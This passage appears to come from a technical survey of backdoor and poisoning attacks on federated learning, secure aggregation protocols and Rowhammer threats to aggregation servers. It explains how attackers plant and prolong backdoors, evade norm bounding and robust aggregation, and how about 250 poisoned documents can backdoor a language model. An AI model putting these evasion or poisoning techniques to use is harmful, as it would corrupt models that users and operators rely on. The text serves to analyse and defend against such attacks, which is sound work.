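Bagdasaryan and colleagues began this line of research in 2018 with two tests. In the first, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 10 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. In the second, 83,293 Reddit users, with an average of 247 posts each, trained a word-prediction model, with 100 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a phrase with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

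The simulated attack was model replacement, in which a client multiplies its update to cancel the effect of averaging. After one attacker took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost every time, then gradually faded. Ordinary data poisoning by one client in one round failed to plant a backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also varied the number of attackers and averaged the backdoor's success rate over 100 rounds. Among the Reddit users, about eight attackers, or 0.01% of participants, were enough for an average of 50%. The model predicts ordinary words correctly at most 20% of the time, so it learned the attacker's phrase much better than normal language. With eight attackers, the server has about a 62% chance of selecting at least one of them within 100 rounds. The wait for selection therefore probably lowered the average more than honest clients' updates did.

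The paper gives two figures for how many data poisoners it would take to achieve the same result: 400 participants in the introduction, and 2.5% of participants, or about 2,080, in the results section. By either figure, honest clients dilute data poisoning far more than they dilute model replacement.

Two conditions favoured the attacker. The server did not limit the length of updates, and in the image test Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave all the training images with the chosen feature to the attacker, so no honest client could correct the model. They say the attack also works when honest clients have similar images, but the backdoor then disappears sooner. The backdoor for green cars was less effective than the one for striped walls. They attribute this to honest clients having more images that resemble green cars.

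### When honest clients know the right answer

Sun and colleagues changed both conditions in 2019. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 images each, and selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify about 300 images of 7s, written by 30 particular people, as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of these images.

An average of one attacker took part in each round when 3.3% of clients were hostile (about 112 people), and one in every ten rounds when 0.33% were (about 11 people). Even without a limit on updates, the backdoor's success depended heavily on the share of hostile clients and declined as that share fell below 1%. Targeting more writers also made the attack harder, because the model had more to learn and honest clients had more examples to correct it with.

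Norm bounding stopped the stronger attacker with little harm to the model's overall performance. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting the norm to 3 prevented the backdoor even with an attacker in every round, while a limit of 5 did so only when the server also added a little random noise. Sun and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs to control many clients to have reasonable success.

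That conclusion depends on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to text. On Reddit comments, three different backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. On short messages sorted by mood, a backdoor worked 43% of the time with a limit of 15, and adding noise reduced this to 35%.

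### Edge cases

Wang and colleagues replied to Sun and colleagues by choosing inputs that honest clients were unlikely to have. They define an edge case as an input whose probability in the ordinary data is below some small number p but above zero, because a completely alien input would be easier to detect. They tested five tasks:

| Task | Clients, N | Selected per round, n | Edge-case inputs | Attacker's answer |
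|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in certain ethnic dress | An unrelated label |
| Mood of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | A negative word |

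Attackers could plant these backdoors when they controlled 0.5% to 1% of clients, which is 400 to 800 people in the Reddit task. A smaller share slowed the attack, but the backdoor still developed if training went on long enough.

Even data poisoning worked, although it had largely failed in the earlier tests. The attacker mixed edge cases with ordinary examples, because the backdoor was weak if the dataset contained too few edge cases or nothing else. Data poisoning is a more serious threat than model replacement in one respect, since the attacker needs no access to the app's software. Chen and colleagues later got similar results on hospital records, where edge-case attacks stayed effective at every share of hostile clients tested.

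Wang and colleagues tested the rarity mechanism directly by dividing the edge-case examples between the attacker and honest clients, who labelled them correctly. The attacker held all of the examples in one version, half in another and a tenth in a third. In all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as honest clients received more of the examples, though it remained fairly strong when they held half. The total number of clients stayed the same, so the additional correctly labelled edge-case examples protected the model.

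The attacks also got past several defences when the attacker took part once every ten rounds. An attacker who controlled its own training kept its update within the norm limit and evaded every rule tested. Krum sometimes selected the hostile update and ignored all the honest ones. It did better against data poisoning, but it also excluded honest clients with unusual data, including those who could correct the backdoor. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of their updates.

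### How long a backdoor lasts

A backdoor matters only if it is still present when the operator releases the model. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why a backdoor can disappear, using the example of a single parameter. The attacker raises the parameter and then stops participating. If honest clients also use that parameter, each later round may push it back down, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive with every round.

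The Neurotoxin attack avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. The attacker finds the small percentage of parameters that changed most in the previous round's combined update and leaves them alone when training the backdoor. This hinders the attacker little, because a few parameters account for most of the change in each round. Because honest clients seldom change the parameters it uses, Neurotoxin can use common words as triggers, unlike edge-case attacks, which rely on inputs that honest clients seldom have.

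Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attackers leave until it works less than half the time. The server always used norm bounding, with the tightest limit that did not slow honest training. In the main word-prediction example, with 8,000 clients and 10 taking part in each round, the ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 67. In another test, shortening the trigger from three words to one common word cut the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 32, but Neurotoxin's only from 123 to 122.

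Including more clients in each round did not prevent this. With 100 clients per round, the lifespans were 56 and 154 rounds. Only 150 of the 300,000 updates in that test (0.05%) were hostile, but the attacker took part on a schedule instead of waiting for random selection, and it controlled 1% of the updates in each of its 150 rounds. An attacker with 0.05% of a real population would usually be selected in rounds scattered across all 3,000, with honest training in between.

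Noise shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the ordinary backdoor from 17 to 13. This fits how Neurotoxin works, because it places the backdoor in parameters that honest clients leave alone, where their updates do little to erase it. Noise changes every parameter, so it partly erases the backdoor instead.

Longer persistence can make up for having fewer attackers. If one appearance is enough to plant a backdoor that lasts L rounds, the chance that it is active when the operator releases the model is

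1 − (1 − M)ⁿᴸ

With eight attackers among Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 83,293 participants and 100 participants selected per round, the formula gives about 17% for a backdoor that lasts 20 rounds and 62% for one that lasts 100. Making a backdoor last five times as long helps the attacker about as much as having five times as many clients. Under norm bounding, one appearance is often not enough to plant a backdoor, so the formula overstates the danger.

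Backdoors also last longer when attackers control a larger share of clients. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found this on small photographs with 10%, 15% and 25% of clients hostile, and suggests that a backdoor becomes effectively irreversible once the share exceeds "a small threshold". It tested no share below 10%, so it does not show whether such a threshold exists at the far smaller shares attackers might reach among phones.

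### Attackers who all pull towards the same model

Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, use differences between honest clients' data in another way. In their attack, CollaPois, the attacker first trains a complete model X with a backdoor and gives it to all its clients. Whenever the server selects one of them, it sends

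ψ(X − θₜ)

where θₜ is the current model and ψ is a random number between a and b, with b at most 1. The random factor makes the hostile updates look less alike. They all point towards X, while honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel out.

Lai and colleagues calculate how many hostile clients are needed to move the model closer to X in one round. They assume that all updates have the same maximum length and that honest updates lean against the attackers. Let β be the angle between an honest update and the direction exactly opposite to the attackers' pull, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, in radians. An honest client then resists with a strength of cos β, which the proof approximates as 1 − β²/2. Setting the hostile pull against the honest resistance gives

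m/N ≥ (2 − μ² − σ²)/(a + b + 2 − μ² − σ²)

The required share falls as the angle between honest updates and direct opposition grows. But the formula gives the smallest shares at large angles, where its approximation of the cosine is poor. The table uses the experiments' values, a = 0.9 and b = 1, and assumes the same angle for every honest update.

| Angle from direct opposition | Hostile share by the formula | Hostile share with the exact cosine |
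|---|---|---|
| 0° | 51% | 51% |
| 60° | 32% | 34% |
| 80° | 2.6% | 15% |
| 89° | Below zero | 1.8% |

The corrected calculation still supports the main idea, because attackers need very few clients when honest updates are almost at right angles to their pull. However, the result is a share of N, so doubling the population doubles the number of attackers required if the honest clients' data stay equally varied. CollaPois therefore weakens the protection from dilution but does not remove it. Moving closer to X in one round also achieves less than planting a working backdoor.

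The experiments used 5,600 clients for classifying the mood of messages and 3,400 for reading handwriting, with about 1% of clients selected in each round. When 1% of clients were hostile, the backdoor worked 83.3% of the time if clients' data differed greatly and 79.9% if they were similar. Differences between clients' data therefore had a much smaller effect than the formula implies. Norm bounding did not stop the attack, which still succeeded up to 91.6% of the time.

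With 0.5% of clients hostile, the backdoor worked about 86% of the time on the quarter of honest clients it affected most. The figure is partly a result of how Lai and colleagues chose that quarter, which was by ranking clients on ordinary accuracy plus the attack's success. Looking at individual clients is still useful, because an average can hide large differences. In one handwriting test, the backdoor worked 98% of the time for the most affected 1% of clients and 32% for the least affected half. The clients at greatest risk had data similar to the attackers'.

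### Splitting a trigger between clients

Some attackers divide a visual trigger into pieces and give each hostile client one piece, so that no single update looks very unusual. The full trigger later activates the backdoor. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) observes that each client contributes a weaker signal, so the attack often needs more hostile clients or more time.

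Feng, Lai and colleagues report in *SADBA* (AAAI 2025) that such backdoors are weaker in federations of 400 to 500 clients than in federations of 100. If a client waits longer to be selected, the pieces arrive further apart, and honest training has more time to erase one before the next arrives.

An attacker can strengthen the backdoor by using more trigger pieces, but the number of clients needed may grow quickly. One existing method assigns each combination of pieces, except the empty set and the full trigger, to a separate client, so k pieces require 2ᵏ − 2 clients. Four pieces require 14 clients and nine require 510, which is more than a system of 400 clients has. Having enough clients to set up the attack does not guarantee that it will succeed.

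Feng and colleagues then recover much of the lost strength with an attack that spreads the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker has, places each trigger where it is most effective, and adjusts training so that hostile clients that lag behind catch up. In a test on pictures of clothing with 100 clients and four pieces for each method, the backdoor still worked 49% of the time 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 31% for the older method.

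There is limited evidence that having more clients in itself weakens these backdoors. The small tests used images of digits and clothing, while the large one used CIFAR-10, so the task changed along with the number of clients. The result also covers only attacks that split the trigger among clients. If splitting stops working, an attacker can give every client the whole trigger.

### More clients at the same hostile share

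*FedLSG* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of clients. It kept 60% of clients hostile while increasing the total from 20 to 50 and then 100, on two datasets of linked items such as photographs and research papers. The backdoor succeeded more often as the number of clients grew, both with the paper's defence and without any. The suggested reason is that the updates became more varied, which resembles the likely explanation for Mouri and colleagues' similar results. However, most of the clients were hostile, so the test provides little evidence about phones.

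In *FedGraph* (2026), the share of hostile clients made a large difference to how often a backdoor worked. The clients fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) under plain averaging. One backdoor with a fixed trigger worked 13% of the time with one hostile client, 15% with two and 73% with three. The error rates reported for the paper's detector fit ten clients per round. If so, the jump came as the hostile share rose from 20% to 30%.

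### A fixed number of poisoned documents

A result from outside federated learning seems to challenge the idea that the attacker's share matters at all. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text that included poisoned documents. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed almost the same as models and datasets grew. The same pattern appeared in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

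The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a large language model. Anthropic puts the number at 250 and limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* describes a trigger that made the model produce gibberish. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports that the poisoned samples made up 0.00016% of the dataset.

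The trigger's rarity probably explains this. Adding clean documents that don't contain the trigger doesn't teach the model to ignore it. Likewise, in federated learning, adding honest clients who never use the trigger does little to counter it directly.

The constant number of poisoned documents does not carry over as easily to federated learning. When a company trains one model on a larger dataset, it usually takes more training steps, so the model still trains on each poisoned document. A federated operator may add clients without adding rounds. Under norm bounding, a fixed number of attackers loses total influence as the population grows, unless the number of rounds grows in proportion.

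The finding also does not mean that an attacker needs 250 phones, because one phone can hold all 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who only poisons documents cannot scale up a phone's update as a model poisoner can. Norm bounding sets one limit on each phone's update, however many poisoned documents the phone holds.

Two other differences make the number 250 unreliable for a phone keyboard. Google's largest keyboard model is about a hundredth the size of the smallest language model in the main experiments, and Google trains its keyboard models with differential privacy, which also limits poisoning. Souly and colleagues did not test poisoned clients, norm bounding or differential privacy, so their study doesn't show how many hostile phones a federated backdoor would need.

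## What protocol tests show about disrupting a secure sum

A client can plant a backdoor through the average of the clients' updates. It can also attack secure aggregation, the protocol that adds up the updates without revealing them.

### Recovering the sum when a phone drops out

In the earlier example, three phones held the numbers 12, 30 and 5, and arithmetic wrapped around at 100. Each pair of phones shared a secret that cancelled in the total. The full protocol also gives each phone an individual mask. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) explains why the protocol needs both. Suppose the individual masks are 20, 64 and 33.

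| Phone | Number | Pairwise secrets | Individual mask | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | +47 and +81 | +20 | 60 |
| Second | 30 | −47 and +26 | +64 | 73 |
| Third | 5 | −81 and −26 | +33 | 31 |

The messages add up to 164, which wraps to 64. The pairwise secrets cancel, but the server still has to subtract the individual masks, which total 117 and wrap to 17. This leaves 47, the correct sum.

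To make this possible, each phone first splits its secrets into pieces and gives them to the others. The third phone can share its mask of 33 by drawing a random line that has height 33 at position 0. If the line rises by 15 at each step, its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 48, 63 and 78, and each phone gets one of these numbers. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the 33, but one point reveals nothing about the 33 if the arithmetic wraps around suitably. Larger systems use curves that take more points to determine.

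If the third phone drops out before sending its message, the server has only 60 and 73, whose sum wraps to 33. The remaining phones hand over their pieces of the missing phone's pairwise secrets, which are 81 and 26, and of their own individual masks, which are 20 and 64. The server subtracts all four numbers, wraps the result, and gets 42, which is 12 + 30.

The individual mask protects a phone whose message is only late. Without it, the third phone would have sent 98, and the server, which now knows 81 and 26, could add them back to get 5. With the mask, the server receives 38, and adding back 81 and 26 does not reveal the 5. The phones must therefore never reveal both kinds of secret for the same phone.

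### How clients can spoil the sum

A hostile phone can send a wrong value. In the earlier example, the first phone changed the total from 47 to 80, which had the same effect as entering 45 instead of 12. If honest numbers lie between 0 and 33, 45 is out of range.

A phone can also enter a permitted number but lie about its mask. If the first phone hides its 12 with a mask of 20 but hands out pieces of the number 50, the server subtracts 30 too much and gets 17 instead of 47. *RoFL* notes that such mismatches can produce any result, and that the original secure aggregation protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct sum.

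Finally, hostile clients can send their masked messages and then withhold the pieces that the server needs to recover the sum. In Flamingo, a randomly chosen committee of clients holds these pieces, and the other clients can leave once they have sent their updates. The server can recover the sum only if hostile and absent members together make up less than a third of the committee. In a committee of 60 with 6 honest members offline, 14 hostile members could stop the round by staying silent. A random committee has at least 14 hostile members about once in a million draws if 5% of the population is hostile, and about 31% of the time if 20% is hostile.

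Flamingo also reuses one secret key over many rounds, so each committee must pass its pieces of the key to the next. In *Chu-ko-nu*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this handover can fail because clients are free to leave.

### Tolerating dropouts and tolerating attackers

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, a later paper with the same first author as Flamingo, define three levels of protection:

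- **Dropout resilience.** If every client follows the protocol, the server gets a sum that includes at least all the clients that stayed online throughout. This promises nothing when a client cheats.
- **Robustness.** The server always gets a result, provided that the hostile and absent shares stay within set limits. The result is the honest clients' true total plus some possible input from each hostile client.
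- **Disruption resistance.** The hostile clients' inputs must also lie within a permitted range.

In the example, the second and third phones' true numbers add up to 35. Robustness alone lets a hostile first phone add any number from 0 to 99, so it can still produce any total because the sum wraps around. Disruption resistance limits its number to between 0 and 33, so the total must be between 35 and 68.

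Dropout resilience alone protects large systems only weakly, because a large pool of participants is very likely to include hostile ones, as Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo point out.

### Checking an update without seeing it

RoFL adds checks to secure aggregation using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment hides a client's number and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can combine the clients' commitments into a commitment to the total without seeing any individual number. A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show that its hidden number has some property, such as being below a limit, without revealing anything else about it.

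Each client seals its update and its mask, and proves that the update's length is within the norm limit. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client. The server also compares the sum of the sealed masks with the total mask it recovered. In the false-mask example, the sealed masks add up to 17 but the recovered total is 47, so the server rejects the result.

Wrapping can make even the length check fail. An update's length is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. If arithmetic wraps at 100, a parameter of 10 has a square of 100, which wraps to 0, so a large update can appear to have zero length. RoFL therefore also requires the client to prove that every parameter is small.

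The server also has to choose a limit without seeing the updates. In RoFL, clients report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. False reports cannot move the median far as long as most clients are honest, and the limit falls as honest updates shrink during training.

For an update with 8,192 parameters and a limit on each parameter, a client took 5.5 seconds to produce the proof and the server took 0.57 seconds to check it, both on a 16-processor cloud machine. At that rate, checking 1,000 clients one after another would take about nine and a half minutes. For this kind of limit, RoFL can save time by checking a random sample of parameters after the client has sealed them all. If 1,000 of 100,000 parameters break the limit and the server checks 1,000, it has about a 0.004% chance of missing every violation. With the same sample size, the chance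 of missing a single oversized parameter is 99%.

### Stopping the round or continuing it

When RoFL's server finds that the masks don't match, it abandons the round and tries again with other clients. Whether an attacker can stop training by causing these failures depends on what share of clients are hostile. If 0.01% are hostile and each round has 1,000 clients, about 90% of selections contain no hostile clients, so trying again usually works. If 1% are hostile, only about one selection in 23,000 contains none.

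ACORN, published by James Bell and others in 2023, has two versions. If clients cheat, ACORN-detect abandons the sum, while ACORN-robust searches for the cheaters and removes their updates. The table follows the comparison in the Armadillo paper, except that RoFL's response to cheating comes from the RoFL paper. An exchange is one message from the server and the clients' replies, and a training round needs several.

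| System | What the server checks | What happens if a client cheats | Exchanges per sum | Work for each client as the round grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Nothing about the update's size | The sum can be wrong | 3 | Constant for most clients if the committee size is fixed; grows with the round for committee members |
| RoFL | Size of the update, total of the masks | The server discards an oversized update but aborts if the masks do not match | 6 | Grows slowly (logarithmically) |
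| ACORN-detect | Size of the update, total of the masks | The server aborts | 7 | Grows slowly |
| ACORN-robust | Size of the update, consistency of the masks | The server removes the cheaters and continues | 9 to 13 with 1,000 clients | Grows slowly |
| Armadillo | Size of the update, encryption, pieces of the key | The server removes the cheaters and continues | 3 | As in Flamingo |

In all five protocols, the server's work grows at least in proportion to the number of clients. ACORN-detect needs seven exchanges because its original version, with six, had a fault. According to Ma and colleagues in the Armadillo paper, an honest client that dropped out of the original version at the wrong moment left the server without information it needed for its final check, so the sum failed even though nobody had cheated.

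### How Armadillo removes cheaters

In Armadillo, each client encrypts its update with its own short key. The server adds up the encrypted updates and has to recover only the sum of the keys to decrypt the total. It can therefore ignore a client that drops out before sending anything.

In the first exchange, every client sends its encrypted update, proofs that the update is within the limits, and pieces of its key for a committee. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and passes the other clients' key pieces to the committee. In the second exchange, the committee members check their pieces and report any that are wrong. In the third, each member adds up its pieces from all clients still on the list, and the server uses these totals to recover the sum of the keys.

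The second exchange is necessary because a hostile client can send a good piece to one member and a bad piece to another. Suppose any two members can recover a key, two honest clients have the keys 4 and 6, and a hostile client has the key 5. The first member receives the pieces 5, 8 and 8, which total 21. The second receives 6 and 10 from the honest clients and leaves out the hostile client's bad piece, so its total is 16. The line through 21 at position 1 and 16 at position 2 has height 26 at position 0, so the two members recover 26. The correct total is 15 with the hostile client or 10 without it.

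Armadillo makes all honest members use the same list. A member that receives a bad piece sends the server a complaint with proof, and the server tells every member to leave out the client responsible. Because complaints need proof, hostile members cannot get honest clients removed. Hostile members can still send false totals, but the server uses error correction to recover the right sum if enough other totals are correct.

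The main test setting has a committee of 512 members and a key of 256 numbers. It tolerates at most 75 hostile members, and the number of absent members plus twice the number of hostile ones must stay below 181. If 5% of all clients are hostile and 5% drop out, a random committee would have about 26 hostile members and 26 absent ones. The chance of exceeding the limits is less than one in a quadrillion.

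A larger hostile share requires a larger committee. With 10% of clients dropping out, Ma and colleagues use 512 members if 1% of clients are hostile, 560 if 5% are, and 832 if 10% are. No committee is large enough if its absent share plus three times its hostile share reaches 100%. With 10% absent, the hostile share must therefore stay below 30%, however many clients the system has. The hostile shares in these tests are well above the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoners, so the design can handle an attacker with far more phones than that.

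### Time and computing cost

With more exchanges, the server has to wait longer in each one for slow clients, because it can leave fewer of them out. A protocol that can lose 10% of its clients in total can lose about 3.3% in each of three exchanges but only 1.1% in each of nine. In simulations with 1,000 clients, the server waited about 12 seconds per exchange in Armadillo and 22.5 to 25.5 seconds in ACORN-robust.

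Ma and colleagues report that Armadillo needed 37 to 55 seconds for a complete sum and ACORN-robust at least 203 to 341, making Armadillo 3.9 to 8.9 times faster. The times are simulated, and ACORN-robust's computing time is estimated because its designers never implemented it. The simulation leaves out the work of ACORN-robust's server, which favours ACORN-robust.

In ACORN-robust, the share of hostile clients also matters more than the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, 90% of runs finish within 9 exchanges if 1% of clients are hostile, 11 if 5% are, and 13 if 10% are. Increasing the round from 500 to 2,000 clients adds at most one exchange. In Armadillo, each additional client adds about 3 milliseconds of server time for an update with roughly 1,000 parameters and 15 milliseconds for one with 16,000. These short times depend on checking many proofs together. A single bad proof makes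 the combined check fail, and the test software then checks every proof separately, so a hostile client can still slow the server down.

Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and tested it on models of up to about 16,000 parameters. At that size, a client needs about 15 seconds of computation on one core of an Apple M4 chip. Google's smallest keyboard models have 2.4 million parameters, about 150 times as many. If computation time grew in proportion, each phone would have to compute for about 37 minutes and upload at least 77 megabytes per round.

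### What a valid proof cannot show

A client can prove that its update is within the limit even if it did not train honestly. Updates within the limit can still move the model, as the calculation for norm bounding showed.

*RoFL* tested this with one hostile client in every round, among 30 clients for handwritten digits and 40 for small photographs. Under the median-based limit, backdoors for common inputs worked less than 10% of the time throughout training. Backdoors for rare inputs reached a 50% success rate after about 75 rounds for digits and 500 for photographs. An attacker that poisoned only its training data and otherwise followed the protocol could still create rare-input backdoors, though they were often weaker. Such a client passes every check in RoFL or Armadillo because its update is the correct result of training on bad data.

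## What a hardware experiment shows about corrupting server memory

Yuan and colleagues propose that clients training correctly on bad data could also corrupt the server's memory through Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. They tested a real memory module and simulated the federated clients, but did not connect the two.

### How Rowhammer works

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the memory has to activate a whole row to read or write anything in it. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row, typically once every 64 milliseconds.

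Activating a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program activates the same row often enough before the next refresh, some bits in a neighbouring row can flip from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1. The rules that keep programs out of each other's memory do not prevent this, because the program accesses only a row it is allowed to use.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each parameter as a 32-bit number, eight bits of which set its scale. Flipping the highest of those eight bits turns a parameter of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would ruin most models. Flipping the lowest of the 32 bits changes the parameter by less than a ten-millionth. The neighbouring row may also hold another program's data, or the tables that control which program can use which memory. A flip there could crash the server or give an attacker extra privileges.

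Early Rowhammer attacks required the attacker to run code on the target computer. *Throwhammer* (Tatar, Konoth and colleagues, 2018) showed that a malicious client could cause bit flips just by sending network packets. The attack relied on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network hardware read and write another computer's memory without involving its processor. The client eventually ran its own code on a server that stored data for other programs. Rowhammer can therefore work over a network, at least when the attacker decides exactly what to send.

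### How sensor noise could reach the server's memory

The attacker that Yuan and colleagues describe has much less control. It puts a printed pattern in front of a camera or plays a barely noticeable sound near a voice assistant. The device's software is unaltered and its login is genuine, so authentication does not keep the device out.

The attack depends on sparse updates. To save bandwidth, some federated systems have each client send only the parameters that changed most, for example the top 0.1%. The attacker designs the disturbance so that the same small group of parameters changes most in every round.

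On an ordinary server, repeated access to the same parameters would often be handled by the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and would not reach main memory. Yuan and colleagues consider a server that its operator has optimised for speed. It keeps the model at a fixed place in main memory and receives updates through RDMA, which bypasses the cache. Repeated updates to the same parameters could then keep activating the same rows of memory and flip bits in neighbouring rows.

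### What the researchers simulated and what they measured

Yuan and colleagues simulated federated systems with 20 to 50 clients. Three of their four models recognised speech and trained on English recordings from Common Voice, a public collection. The fourth, MobileNetV3, classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The researchers imitated playback and printing in software, for instance by adding background noise to the recordings and paper texture to the photographs.

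A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, designed the disturbances. Its reward rose when the clients kept updating the same closely spaced parameters and fell when the disturbance became easier to notice. While learning, the agent had access to the clients' inputs and to which parameters their updates changed.

The main measure was the repeated-update rate, the share of parameters updated in one round that are updated again in the next. If one round changes parameters 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the next changes 2, 3, 4 and 9, the rate is 75%. With the disturbances, rates ranged from 53.7% to 76.0%. Without them, the rate in tests on speech models was about 8% to 10%. This suggests that the agent learned to concentrate the updates.

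In a separate test, the researchers connected a 16-gigabyte DDR4 memory module to a circuit board that sends commands directly to memory. They counted the activations needed within 64 milliseconds to flip bits in at least 95% of rows. With one active neighbouring row, this took 185,000 to 265,000 activations, depending on the stored data, and about 240,000 on average. With active rows on both sides, it took 115,000 to 165,000. Bits in some rows flip sooner, so an attacker who does not care which row changes may need fewer activations.

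These flips came from direct commands to the module, with no federated training involved. A formula links the two parts of the study:

expected activations = R × B × t / S

R is the repeated-update rate, B is the memory's bandwidth, t is the 64 milliseconds between refreshes, and S is the size of one sparse update. B × t / S is the number of updates that would fit into one refresh period if they used all the bandwidth. The table lists this number for each model, along with the repeated-update rate needed to reach 240,000 activations.

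| Model | Parameters | Updates per 64 ms, top 0.1% sent | Updates per 64 ms, top 0.05% sent | Rate needed at 0.1% | Rate needed at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer-CTC-S | 8.7 million | 296,000 | 592,000 | 81% | 41% |
| Squeezeformer-XS | 9.0 million | 286,000 | 572,000 | 84% | 42% |
| QuartzNet 5x5 | 6.7 million | 192,000 | 384,000 | Over 100% | 63% |
| MobileNetV3 Small | 2.9 million | 444,000 | 888,000 | 54% | 27% |

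The estimated activations exceed the threshold of 240,000 for one model, MobileNetV3, when clients send the top 0.1% of parameters, and for all four models when they send the top 0.05%. At 0.05%, QuartzNet has the lowest estimate, about 273,000. MobileNetV3's estimates are about 280,000 at 0.1% and 520,000 at 0.05%. They are the highest mainly because the model is small. Smaller updates take less time to transfer, so the formula fits more of them into 64 milliseconds.

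### Whether updates could arrive fast enough

For MobileNetV3 at 0.05%, the formula assumes 888,000 updates in 64 milliseconds, or about 14 million a second. With 50 clients, each would have to send about 280,000 updates a second, although a client normally trains on its data before sending an update. Yuan and colleagues call the number of updates an upper bound because it ignores communication overhead, the server's processing time and cache effects. They compare it with the threshold to test whether a flip is feasible, but the comparison does not guarantee one.

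Even very large federated systems fall far short of this rate. Google selected at least 6,500 phones per round for its keyboard models. If 6,500 updates arrived within the same 64 milliseconds, and 76% of them activated the same row, that row would get fewer than 5,000 activations, about 2% of the average threshold. Real phones finish training at different times, so their updates would arrive over a much longer period. The formula counts only one activation per update, but a server might activate a row several times while processing one update, which would help the attacker.

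It is also doubtful that the devices in the scenario have a direct path into the server's memory. RDMA is common in data centres, but a phone or voice assistant usually reaches the server over the internet. Organisations that train a model together might use RDMA, but such systems have few clients.

### The missing indices

A sparse update must include which parameters changed as well as their new values. Yuan and colleagues count this indexing information in their definition of an update's size, but the numbers in their table match the size of the parameter values alone.

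MobileNetV3 has 2.9 million parameters, so the top 0.1% is 2,900 values, or 2,900 bytes at one byte each. Dividing the roughly 1.29 billion bytes that the researchers allow per refresh period by 2,900 gives about 444,000 updates, the number in the table. This calculation leaves no bytes for indices.

If each value came with a four-byte index, a common size for an integer, the update would be five times as large. MobileNetV3's estimates would drop to about 56,000 activations at 0.1% and 104,000 at 0.05%. Both are below every threshold measured, including the lowest one for a row with active neighbours on both sides. The other three models would stay below 60,000 even at the highest repeated-update rate.

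A more compact format would reduce the estimates less. Three bytes are enough to number 2.9 million parameters, and with three-byte indices MobileNetV3's estimates would be about 70,000 and 130,000. The higher estimate exceeds the lowest threshold for rows with two active neighbours, but none of the thresholds for rows with one active neighbour. Whether an estimate exceeds any threshold therefore depends on the size of the indices, even if updates could fill the memory's whole bandwidth.

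### From repeated parameters to activated rows

The repeated-update rate describes parameters, but Rowhammer depends on how often individual memory rows are activated. Yuan and colleagues also measured how closely the updated parameters lay together in the model, but their formula leaves this out. If an update's parameters are scattered, the memory has to activate several rows to store them. The tested module allows at most about 1.3 million activations in 64 milliseconds within one section of memory. If every update needed ten rows in that section, each row could get no more than about 130,000 activations in that time. Repeated writes to a row that is already active also may not count as new activations.

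The memory's protections make flips harder still. Server memory often has extra bits for error correction, which can repair an isolated flip. DDR4 modules may also detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Yuan and colleagues say their measured thresholds leave enough spare activations to get around this protection. But the activations would need to be arranged deliberately, which is difficult for an attacker who controls only the sound near a microphone.

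Newer memory has stronger protection of this kind. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how the protection in DDR5 modules operates. They found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4 and concluded that an effective attack needs precise timing over many refreshes. An attacker who works by disturbing sensors would find such timing hard to achieve, because federated updates arrive whenever clients finish training.

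### Why honest clients cannot outvote a bit flip

The results do not show that federated traffic can flip bits, but the proposed attack points to a weakness in the assumption that having many clients protects the server. Norm bounding and robust aggregation limit how far hostile values can move the model. Rowhammer instead depends on where and how often the server accesses its memory, so the values in the updates may look ordinary. Honest clients can outweigh a hostile value in the average, but they cannot undo the memory row activations caused by an attacker's updates.

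*Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips* (Vuillod, Hector and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who runs a program on one client's machine and flips bits in the copy of the model in that client's memory to plant a backdoor. The main setting had 10 clients, and the server selected 5 per round.

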